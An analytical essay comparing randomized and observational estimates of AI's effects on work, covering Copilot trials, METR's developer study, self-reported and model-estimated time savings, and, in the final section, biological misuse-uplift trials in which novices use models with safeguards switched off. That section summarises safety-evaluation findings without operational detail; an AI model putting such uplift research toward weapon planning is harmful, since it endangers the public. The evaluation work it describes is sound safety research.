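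Microsoft, which owns GitHub, emailed a random half of 1,746 developers an invitation to use Copilot in September 2022. The consulting firm Accenture offered Copilot to 61 percent of 320 developers in July 2023, with a training session and encouragement from managers. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all of its 3,054 developers that autumn but randomized the order, so some teams got access six weeks before others. After exclusions, the three trials covered 4,867 developers.

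Many of those offered Copilot did not sign up. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of the invited group signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure reached 42.5 percent only after two reminders the following February. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, because people in the control group had begun asking for Copilot too. By then, the two groups had only recently started to differ much in use. At Accenture, take-up leveled off at a little over 60 percent.

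Because so many people declined, Cui and colleagues used the random invitation as an instrumental variable. This method uses only the differences in Copilot use that the lottery caused, and in its simplest form it is the division that gives the complier effect. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, invited developers completed 3.9 percent more pull requests than the others, with a standard error of 3.8. The corresponding estimated effect of adopting Copilot was 22.2 percent, with a standard error of 22.0. These figures imply that the invitation raised adoption by an average of about 18 percentage points (3.9 ÷ 0.18 is roughly 22). Dividing by 0.18 multiplies both the effect and its standard error by nearly six.

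The data were noisy, since Microsoft's developers completed no pull requests in 63 percent of weeks. To get a more precise estimate, Cui and colleagues gave more weight to the weeks when adoption differed most between the invited and uninvited groups, then combined the results from the three firms. They estimated that adopting Copilot raised completed pull requests by 26.08 percent, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 46 percent.

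Accenture had started another trial in April 2023 but abandoned it after layoffs removed 42 percent of the participants. The estimate for the 204 who remained was a 39 percent fall, with a standard error of 37 percentage points. Including that trial would lower the combined gain to 21 percent.

### The same developers without the lottery

Cui and colleagues also ran a difference-in-differences analysis that did not use the invitations. It compared the change in each developer's output after they first used Copilot with the change among other developers over the same weeks. The firms, people and measure of output were the same as in the trials, which removes several of the usual reasons the two estimates might differ. The lottery still influenced when people started, so the analysis is not purely observational, but that should tend to bring the estimates closer together.

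The table gives both estimates of the percentage increase in pull requests, with standard errors in brackets. The last column shows the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap's standard error, which is calculated as if the estimates were independent.

| | Difference-in-differences | Trial | Gap | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.6 (2.5) | 27.4 (12.9) | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Accenture | 52.7 (9.5) | 17.9 (18.7) | −34.7 | −1.7 |
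| Electronics manufacturer | 1.7 (2.5) | 54.0 (42.6) | 52.3 | 1.2 |
| All three combined | 6.2 (1.7) | 26.1 (10.3) | 19.8 | 1.9 |

Cui and colleagues separately estimated the effect for the period starting three months after adoption, when developers had had time to learn the tool. Difference-in-differences gave a gain of 10.55 percent (standard error 3.35), and the experimental variation gave 31.51 percent (standard error 22.17). The gap is 20.96 points, with a standard error of √(3.35² + 22.17²) = 22.4, so z is 0.9. The 90 percent interval for the gap runs from −16 to 58 points. The data therefore do not establish whether the two estimates agree or differ, a result Steiner and Wong call indeterminacy.

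The estimates come from the same developers, so they are not really independent, but this hardly matters here because almost all the uncertainty comes from the trial. Even if they were perfectly correlated, positively or negatively, the standard error would be between 19 and 26 points and z between 0.8 and 1.1.

The combined result looks more like a real disagreement, with z at 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. But the two combined estimates weight the firms differently, because each method gives the most weight to the firms where it is most precise. Based on the published standard errors, the electronics manufacturer gets 49 percent of the weight in the combined difference-in-differences estimate and only 6 percent in the combined trial estimate, while Accenture gets 3 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second. With the trial's weights, the combined difference-in-differences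 estimate would be 20.9 percent instead of 6.2, only 5 percentage points below the trial's. But a large overestimate at Accenture would then be canceling an underestimate at Microsoft, so the smaller gap isn't good evidence that the methods agree either.

The 53 percent estimate for Accenture is fragile because developers there averaged only 0.13 pull requests a week before the trial, so a gain of that size amounts to one extra pull request about every 15 weeks. When Cui and colleagues switched to a Poisson model, which is designed for counts and estimates proportional changes, the difference-in-differences estimate at Accenture fell to 22.5 percent, close to the trial's 17.9. The same switch lowered the Microsoft estimate only slightly, from 7.6 to 6.8 percent. Without a trial, an analyst would have had reason to distrust the Accenture estimate but not the Microsoft one.

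These trials could not have shown close agreement, no matter what the observational estimate was. Even if the two combined figures had been identical, the 90 percent interval for the gap between them would have extended 17 points in each direction, about two-thirds of the estimated effect.

### Why the observational estimate might be lower

If the gap at Microsoft is real, it may arise because the two methods estimate effects on different groups. Difference-in-differences estimates the effect on everyone who adopted Copilot, while the trial estimates the effect on those who adopted it because of the invitation. Cui and colleagues suggest that people in the second group could have had more to gain, for example if they were junior developers who still read all their email. Developers with below-median tenure at Microsoft were more likely to adopt Copilot. Their output rose by 27 to 39 percent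 on three measures, compared with 8 to 13 percent for longer-serving colleagues, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The estimates also weight the weeks differently. Microsoft's 27.4 percent gives heavy weight to the spring of 2023, when the invited group had responded to the reminders and the controls were still waiting. Without that weighting, the trial's estimate is 10.5 percent, much closer to the 7.6 percent from difference-in-differences. The unweighted estimate has a standard error of 24.8, so the two could be close by chance, but an analyst who preferred it would have seen hardly any gap to explain.

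The observational estimate may also be biased, because people may try a new tool when their work changes. If developers tended to turn on Copilot when they moved to an unfamiliar project, their output would have dropped for a while anyway, and a difference-in-differences estimate would count that drop as an effect of Copilot. This bias would run in the opposite direction from the one in job training studies, where people enrolled after a bad spell and were likely to recover anyway.

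Using earlier adopters for comparison may also cause bias. By January 2024, 76 percent of the invited developers at Microsoft and 64 percent of the original controls had adopted Copilot, so a late adopter's comparison group was mostly people who already used it. If Copilot's benefits grow with practice, those people are still improving because of Copilot, and subtracting their improvement makes the effect look too small. The difference-in-differences estimates did grow, from 2.2 percent in the first three months to 10.6 percent afterwards. The trial's corresponding estimates were 32.4 and 31.5 percent, but they are too noisy to rule out growth.

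The trial's estimate could also be too high, because it is calculated on the assumption that the invitation affected output only by getting people to use Copilot. Microsoft's email described Copilot as a way to be more productive, and Accenture added training and managers' encouragement. If an email raised output by 1 percent just by motivating people, dividing by an 18-percentage-point difference in adoption would add nearly 6 percentage points to the estimated effect of Copilot.

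Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied a rollout to tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers and estimated that adopters merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have. That is close to the 26 percent from the Copilot trials, but the similarity does not validate either estimate, because the tools in the rollout were coding agents, which can carry out whole tasks, and nobody randomized access to them.

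### Social scientists who chose an agent and social scientists who were given one

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that also followed researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. The company recruited quantitative social scientists who did not yet use such agents, gave a random 400 of them access to its own agent, Claude Code, for two months from March 2026, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. The journalist Hamza Faisal reports in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026) that the study had 560 controls and 248 existing adopters, and that about four-fifths of both randomized groups answered the final survey.

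| | Free access compared with controls | Existing adopters compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | 14% more | 24% more |
| Papers submitted or posted | 3.5% more (95% interval −6.4% to 14.5%) | 27% more |
| Quality, as scored by an AI model | About the same | 0.28 standard deviations higher |

Selection probably explains much of the adopters' lead, and Faisal reports that the researchers attribute the lead to it. But the difference between the columns, which is 10 of the 24 points in projects and nearly all of the lead in papers, does not measure selection bias, because the columns describe different effects on different people.

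The trial estimated the effect of offering two months' free access to people who had not sought out an agent. Some of them will have used it little, and the controls were free to get one themselves. Anthropic found that 34 percent of the researchers with free access used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25 percent of the controls. The figures were 42 and 35 percent for analysis, and 39 and 28 percent for checking the robustness of results. Among the social scientists surveyed, regular use of coding agents rose from 20 to 40 percent between March and October. After the free months, 31 percent of those who had received them paid for a Claude subscription, but so did 14 percent of the controls.

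The adopters, by contrast, used agents regularly and by choice. The effects of access and regular use can differ greatly. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found in a trial with 7,137 office workers that access to an AI tool cut the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, while the reduction for people who used it in more than half of the weeks was 3.6 hours.

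Converting Anthropic's result to an effect of use could reverse the comparison. Suppose free access raised the use of coding agents by 30 percentage points over the six months. The complier effect on projects would then be 14 ÷ 0.3, or about 47 percent, which is almost twice the adopters' lead. For papers it would be about 12 percent, with an interval from −21 to 48 percent that includes the adopters' 27 percent. The complier effect on projects would fall below the adopters' lead only if the gap in use exceeded 58 points. The groups differed by 17 points in paid subscriptions after the free months, though the gap in use was probably wider while access was free.

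Taken literally, an effect of 47 percent implies that without agents, the adopters would have started fewer projects than other people. That is hard to believe, because the adopters also publish more. More likely, free access for a limited time prompted people to start projects they had been putting off, which would produce a burst that regular users no longer show. Either way, the trial's figure for projects does not show how much of the adopters' lead is due to selection bias.

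The results for papers provide better evidence of selection. A paper often takes more than six months, so the trial had little chance of finding an effect on papers even if agents will eventually produce one. The adopters had used agents for longer, but some of their papers probably came from projects they had begun before using agents. Yet their lead was at least as large for papers as for new projects, which agents could affect much sooner. If agents had caused most of the lead, it should have been larger for new projects. This comparison works like a weak placebo test, and it suggests that many adopters were already more productive.

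Adopters also differ from other social scientists in ways a survey can record. The technology news site The Decoder describes an Anthropic study in which coding agents were over twice as common among social scientists with typically male names as among those with typically female names, even within the same discipline and career stage. Economists had the highest adoption rate, at 39 percent. Fields differ in how many papers a researcher normally writes, so a raw comparison of adopters with non-adopters partly reflects differences between economics and other fields.

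Anthropic's data could support a cleaner test. Based on the reported percentages, nearly 80 of the 560 controls later paid for Claude. An analyst could compare controls who adopted an agent during the six months with those who did not, adjusting for field and pre-trial output, and then compare the result with the complier effect for the same period. Both would at least estimate the effect of use among people who started as non-adopters. The comparison would still be imprecise with so few adopters, and both estimates would depend on researchers' self-reported output.

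### Customer-service agents before and after

Companies often judge a tool by comparing the same staff before and after they receive it. Figures from the Alibaba trial make it possible to check this method against a fairly precise benchmark. Ni and colleagues report averages for the customer-service agents with access to the AI assistant, covering the four weeks before they received it and the four weeks after. These are the changes, alongside the trial's estimates of the effect of access:

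| | Before and after | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | −6.2% | −7.9% |
| Length of chat | −5.0% | −1.1% |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | +0.11 | +0.042 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −0.03 | −0.012 |
| Share of customers returning with the same problem | No change | No significant effect |

The before-and-after comparison made the reduction in chat length look more than four times as large as it was, and the improvement in ratings more than twice as large. A little of the gap may come from different ways of averaging, since the trial's estimates use daily figures and, for the two time measures, logarithms. Most of it must be change that would have happened without the tool. All the agents in the trial had been in the job for less than a year, and most had started four or five months earlier, so they were probably still getting faster and better at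 the work. The season may have mattered too, because the trial ran through the Lunar New Year holiday.

No agent at Alibaba chose whether to have access, so the error was not caused by more capable people choosing the tool. A comparison group of equally new agents without access would have revealed the trend. The error also varied by outcome, as it did with the Windows feature, and the before-and-after figure for the time needed to identify a problem was slightly too small.

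When people can choose whether to use an AI tool, the kind of worker who takes it up varies by workplace. The social scientists who adopted AI agents early were more productive than their colleagues, while at Alibaba the customer service agents with lower ratings and longer chats made more use of the assistant. At Microsoft, developers who had completed fewer pull requests before the trial were more likely to adopt Copilot at first, but by the end the more productive developers were slightly more likely to have adopted it. An analyst therefore can't correct observational estimates of AI's effects by taking off a standard percentage, because the right correction for Microsoft in 2022 might have had the wrong sign a year later.

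*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) provides one of the best-known estimates of AI's effect on work. It used the staggered introduction of an AI assistant at a software company, with data on 5,172 customer-support agents, and found that access raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent. Before the main rollout, the company had also run a seven-week randomized pilot with only about 50 agents.

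A pilot of that size is a poor benchmark. If the standard deviation of output across agents is 40 percent of the average, two groups of 25 would give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and an estimated gain of 15 percent would have a 95 percent interval from −7 to 37. Adjusting for each agent's earlier output would narrow the interval, but probably not enough to distinguish a true gain of 15 percent from one of 8. Without that adjustment, reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 700 agents.

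A company introducing a tool to thousands of people has enough staff to estimate its effect both ways. It could draw lots for the order in which teams get access, then estimate the effect once using the lottery and once ignoring it. The electronics manufacturer in the Copilot study did randomize the order, but its trial estimate has a standard error of 43 points because the last teams waited only six weeks.

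## Can users or language models report how much time AI saved?

Users can report fairly accurately how long a task took them, but they have badly misjudged how long it would have taken without AI. The clearest evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which describes a randomized trial by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took about two hours on average, and when AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5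 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Trial result | 19% more |

METR (2026) gives the slowdown a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. This result is out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed, because the trial used tools from the first half of 2025. By early 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more, although selection problems had made its follow-up trial hard to interpret. The 2025 trial is still useful as a test of self-report, because it compared what programmers believed with a randomized benchmark for the same tasks. Even if the true slowdown was only 2 percent, the programmers' estimate after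 the study was 22 percentage points too favorable.

The programmers had kept track of their time. The trial's main result uses their self-reported hours, and on a subset of tasks with screen recordings, the reported hours gave a slowdown of 24 percent and the recordings gave 25 percent. The programmers also had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they could not.

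The programmers misjudged how long their tasks would have taken without AI, which they never observed. Suppose a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI and took 119 with it. A programmer who knows it took 119 minutes but thinks AI saved 20 percent must believe it would have taken about 149 without AI. These programmers were in a better position to judge than most people who answer surveys, because they had just done nearly half of their tasks without AI, on the same projects. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter, but others noticed no difference.

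In May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had collected survey answers and field-trial results from the same people on the same measure.

### Errors in both directions

People have also underestimated how much AI helped them. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers for a set exercise, writing a simple web server, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to GitHub Copilot. Among the 70 who finished the exercise and completed the survey, those with Copilot took an average of 71 minutes and the others 161, a reduction of 55.8 percent. But the Copilot group estimated that Copilot had raised their productivity by only 35 percent. If they meant speed, they were further off than the 55.8 percent figure suggests, because finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working 126 percent faster.

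The control group, which had only watched a one-minute demonstration of Copilot, also guessed 35 percent on average. So the people who had used Copilot may have been reporting what programmers generally expected of such a tool rather than their own experience.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts these two trials and suggests that AI can exceed expectations on small, well-defined tasks but fall short of them on large, established projects, even for senior programmers. The trials also differed in their tools, participants and question wording, so the kind of task may not fully explain the different results.

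Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found large overestimates on much simpler tasks. For *The efficiency-gain illusion*, they ran three experiments with a total of 2,691 people, using tasks such as adding two numbers or naming five Olympic medalists. In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, with or without a chatbot at random:

| Average time | Predicted | Actual |
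|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99 seconds | 94 seconds |
| With AI | 43 seconds | 86 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted the unaided time well but expected the chatbot to be twice as fast as it was. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average. On the easier half of the tasks, using the chatbot added 10 seconds. One group made the predictions and another did the tasks, so the comparison shows that expectations were wrong on average but can't show how wrong any one person was.

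Experience didn't help, at least within a single session. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either alone or with AI. Those who had used AI were afterwards more inclined to think it was faster for easy tasks, and they chose it for 44.5 percent of later tasks, compared with 27.7 percent for those who had worked alone.

*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, also found that positive results were most common for perceived productivity, while objective measures were more often neutral or negative. The perceived and objective results often come from different studies of different tools, so the difference between them does not measure how much any group of users overestimated their productivity.

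### Speed and value

Even an accurate report of time saved may not show how much more someone achieves with AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times.

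In a note on how people change their tasks once they have AI, METR (2026) explains why speed and value can differ. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours a day writing four documents and four pull requests, each of which takes an hour. If AI halves the time needed for a pull request and the programmer still spends four hours on each kind of work, they now finish four documents and eight pull requests.

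The old day's work would now take six hours instead of eight, so the programmer does it 8 ÷ 6 times as fast, a gain of 33 percent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI instead of eight, so the programmer does it 12 ÷ 8 times as fast, a gain of 50 percent. The gain in value depends on how useful the extra pull requests are. In METR's example, value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so it rises from 4 to about 5.7, a gain of 41 percent.

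The three figures move further apart when AI makes one kind of work much cheaper. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while everything else stays the same, the gains are:

| Measure | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value | 41% | 124% |
| Speed on the new tasks | 50% | 200% |

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that adds much less value than the time saved suggests. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the other 36 hours of work. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so the researcher could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the research has barely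 advanced any faster than before.

So the survey's 3x could be accurate for the tasks people now do and still be a poor measure of uplift. This is a mismatch of estimands, as with access and use in the Alibaba trial, and it affects usage logs too.

In METR's model, the gain in value always lies between the two speed gains, but this assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The 2025 trial gives reason to doubt that assumption. Programmers who wrongly think AI saves time on some tasks may take on more such tasks and produce less. METR acknowledges that such mistakes could reverse the order of the measures.

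The survey's value figures are also uncertain. Two of METR's questions should have produced roughly the same answers but did not. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work 10 or more times as valuable. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change.

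METR's staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group it examined. METR suspects they answered more realistically because they knew about the 2025 trial, but it also considers that they may have overcorrected, or that AI may help less with their work. If knowing about the trial did lower their answers, other people's reports could also change with news about AI, even if the tools save them the same amount of time.

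### What a model can infer from a transcript

Researchers can have a language model estimate time savings instead of asking users. In a study of 100,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic had Claude read each one and estimate how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had taken with it. Claude's estimates averaged about 90 minutes per task without AI and an 80 percent time saving with it. The randomized trials Anthropic lists for comparison found smaller effects, ranging from a 56 percent saving to a slowdown.

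Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. It first reworded the instructions and found correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between the resulting estimates of unaided time, which shows that Claude answers similarly when the wording changes. It then gave Claude the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which programmers had recorded how long the work took. The rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the recorded times was 0.44, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering of the tasks and 0 an ordering unrelated to the right one. The programmers' own advance estimates scored 0.50, although they knew the code. On a measure that also reflects how far apart the times are, the programmers had a clearer lead, 0.67 to 0.46.

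This second check tests whether Claude can predict how long a task takes, not whether it can estimate how much time AI saves. A saving depends on two times for the same task, one with AI and one without, and these records contain only one. A rank correlation also stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same factor, even though the estimated saving would then be wrong. Suppose a user finishes a task in 15 minutes with AI, and Claude estimates that it would have taken 75 minutes without it, a saving of 80 percent. If Claude's estimates of unaided time are always twice the truth, the real saving is 60 percent. If they are always five times the truth, AI saved no time. In METR's trial, the programmers' forecasts of task length correlated well with the actual times, even though they were wrong about whether AI would save time.

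The time with AI is also uncertain, because Claude has no data on what the user does outside the conversation. Suppose a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes in the chat, a saving of 80 percent. If the user then spends 27 minutes checking and correcting the result, the saving falls to 50 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out this extra time could make its estimates too high.

Anthropic applied its estimates to broad categories of work and calculated that they implied an extra 1.8 percentage points of US productivity growth a year for ten years. METR also objects to using the 80 percent figure for the whole economy, because people tend to bring Claude the tasks it is good at. A translator might finish a simple paragraph five times as fast with Claude but get much less help with the rest of the work in the same category.

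METR tried a similar method on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. GPT-5 estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful work by hand. METR estimated how long the staff had spent by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by hand by the estimated time spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

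The study's author treats these factors as a "soft upper bound" on uplift, partly because some of the work was optional. One staff member would not have done 3.5 of eight sampled pieces of work without AI, and these made up about 47 percent of the estimated unaided time for the sample. The staff also specialize in their work, so they might have done it without AI faster than the generic engineer whose time GPT-5 was asked to estimate.

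The transcripts also leave out the rest of the day. Someone who is 4 times as fast during four hours of coding, then spends four hours in meetings, is only 2.5 times as fast over the whole day. The upper bound is not strict, because people might gain even more from AI on work the transcripts do not cover, although the author doubts that these staff did.

METR compared GPT-5's estimates of how long tasks would have taken without AI with 34 estimates by staff, most of them about their own transcripts. The two sets correlated strongly (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), but GPT-5's estimates typically differed from the staff's by a factor of 2 to 3 and were mostly higher. Nobody had timed the same tasks without AI, so the staff estimates were guesses too. On some days METR also asked staff how much faster Claude Code had made them, and their answers were all lower than the factors calculated from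 their transcripts. If people overestimate their time savings, as they did in the 2025 trial, the real factors were even lower than the staff's answers.

### Can a biased measure still rank tasks or track change?

A measure that is always too high by the same factor can still be useful. If every reported speedup is twice the real one, a task with a reported speedup of 6x still benefits more than one with 3x, and a rise from 3x to 4x over a year is a real improvement of one-third. But the bias has to be the same across tasks for the ranking to be right, and stay the same over time for the trend to be right.

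There is reasonable evidence that people and models can rank tasks by length. Programmers and Claude both did so moderately well. In medicine, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* cites earlier research in which health workers overestimated their time on documentation, often by as much as a factor of two, but their estimates correlated moderately with the actual times.

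Ranking tasks by how much AI helps is harder, and there is little evidence that people can do it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), by a pseudonymous blogger, tested whether programmers could. AI reduced the time by 12 percent on tasks where programmers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the others. This suggests that their forecasts contained some information about AI's effect. But TFD chose the one-hour cutoff after trying other approaches, partly because it produced a larger contrast, and did not calculate how much of the difference could be due to chance.

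Users may at least get the direction right. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, clinicians who used an AI tool to draft their notes reported saving time, and the records system also showed less time spent on notes. But the study did not assign the tool at random, so this agreement does not show that the tool caused the saving.

The bias in users' reports has varied between trials. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they worked at 0.84 times their unaided speed, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the true figure. If the 35 percent in the Copilot trial meant a gain in speed, the programmers' estimate there was 0.6 times the true figure. Using the first trial to correct reports from the second would have made those reports less accurate.

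The bias in models' estimates also seems to depend on the length of the task. Anthropic found that Claude overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones, which can distort comparisons of how much time AI saves on different tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for both a 10-minute task and a 10-hour task, and Claude estimates that they would have taken 20 minutes and 6 hours without it. AI then appears to save 75 percent of the time on the short task and only 17 percent on the long one. If people start giving AI longer tasks, the same bias could also make its benefits appear to shrink.

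*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models predicted how long they themselves would take. One small model's estimates were 1.79 times the actual time for easy tasks and 0.39 times for very hard ones. Estimating a person's time is a different problem, but these results are another reason not to assume a constant bias.

The best case for tracking change comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public code repository for Codex, its coding agent. Three language models estimated how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI then added up the estimated hours for each contributor on each day. In the second quarter of 2025, this total exceeded 24 hours on 2 percent of contributors' working days, and a year later it did so on 8 percent. The first figure is based on only two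 such days out of 101, but the share was about 1 percent in the next two quarters, so the rise in 2026 does not depend on an unusually low starting point.

The same three models estimated the hours for all the pull requests, so a change of model cannot explain the trend. Their estimates agreed closely on which pull requests would take longest, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but much less on the number of hours. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, so the trend is more believable than the estimated hours themselves.

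However, all three models could make the same mistake. If contributors let AI write longer code for the same job, or take on work they would once have skipped, the estimated hours will rise faster than the value of what they produce. Epoch AI treats its figures as only an upper bound on time saved. It also notes that METR's check against human estimates does not apply to Epoch AI's estimates, because METR's judge read condensed transcripts of coding sessions, while Epoch AI's judges read descriptions and code changes.

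In METR's survey, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. This is weaker evidence of a trend because respondents gave all three answers at once, so the rise partly reflects how they remembered the earlier tools. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their expectations match their later reports, but not whether either is accurate.

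These measures are more useful for sorting tasks by length than for deciding where AI helps most. A trend is also more credible when the same models judge the work from every period, although changes in the work can alter the models' bias. METR's transcript study proposes checking the method against a randomized trial. One trial could show how large the bias is for one group of people and one set of tools. Testing whether the bias stays the same would take at least two trials, with different tools or different kinds of work.

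## What predicts the misuse uplift measured in trials?

Neither models' test scores nor experts' forecasts have reliably predicted how much AI helps novices with tasks that resemble misuse. In the largest laboratory trial so far, AI helped less than people had expected from the test scores and forecasts. AI companies' threat reports do not estimate uplift. Nobody appears to have published a within-study comparison of misuse uplift, which would measure how far an observational estimate is from the randomized one.

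### What a misuse trial randomizes

In a typical misuse-uplift trial, researchers recruit novices and randomly assign half of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other half to use the internet alone. Everyone then attempts a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as an attack. The researchers often switch off the models' safeguards to measure the most help the models could give.

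Researchers cannot ethically give AI to a random half of would-be attackers and measure how many succeed, so they test volunteers on a stand-in task instead. If AI doubles the share of students who complete that task, its effect on real attacks could be smaller, because attackers also have to obtain materials and avoid detection. It could also be larger, because some attackers would persist for longer than paid volunteers. Even if an observational estimate matched the trial result exactly, researchers would still have to judge how far that result applies to real attacks.

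The people who run these trials worry about the same gap. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that making the simulated networks realistic enough was a big challenge in a cybersecurity study. Another complained that people confuse how well novices use AI today with how well they will use the same model after a few years of practice. A trial can measure only the first, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the second. The public record is also incomplete, because the researchers did not expect, for security or commercial reasons, to publish three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews.

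### Large gains at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. With models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent. The paper reports this as 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. On one test, about human pathogens, the average score did rise fourfold, from 0.104 to 0.413.

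The design supports less certainty than the interval suggests. Ten people without science backgrounds answered all the written questions, alternating in a fixed order between having AI and not having it. Only the other 47, who mostly did one programming or design task each, were randomly assigned to a condition. Alternating removes fixed differences between people, but ten people are a small sample for a claim about novices in general. Most of the ten were also paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they may not have tried very hard when they had no AI.

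AI made no clear difference on a long virology problem, where the average score was 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone a published paper explaining the central method, and they suspect it provided the help that AI would otherwise have given. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If they are right about the paper, the same model can produce a large uplift or none, depending on what the comparison group is given to read.

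Anthropic has found gains on a different kind of computer task, writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. In the trials described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days. Those who had the internet and Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Each group had 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, although OpenAI had run one in 2024.

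Someone with a better plan is still far from having a working weapon. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had run uplift studies. Many of them considered planning on paper a highly dubious proxy for a realistic threat.

### Little or no gain in the laboratory

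The first laboratory trials were too small to show much. Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2024 and saw no sign of uplift, but even the participants without AI did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly assigned ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology lab to work with or without ChatGPT. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed a three-day task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. Given one success in the control group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people with ChatGPT had succeeded. Staff also helped participants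 who got stuck, which could have narrowed the gap.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should give up on statistical significance and record in detail how people use AI at each step. Such records are a good way to learn where AI helps or misleads, but they cannot show how much difference AI makes overall.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modeled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google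 and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so, a ratio of 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62).

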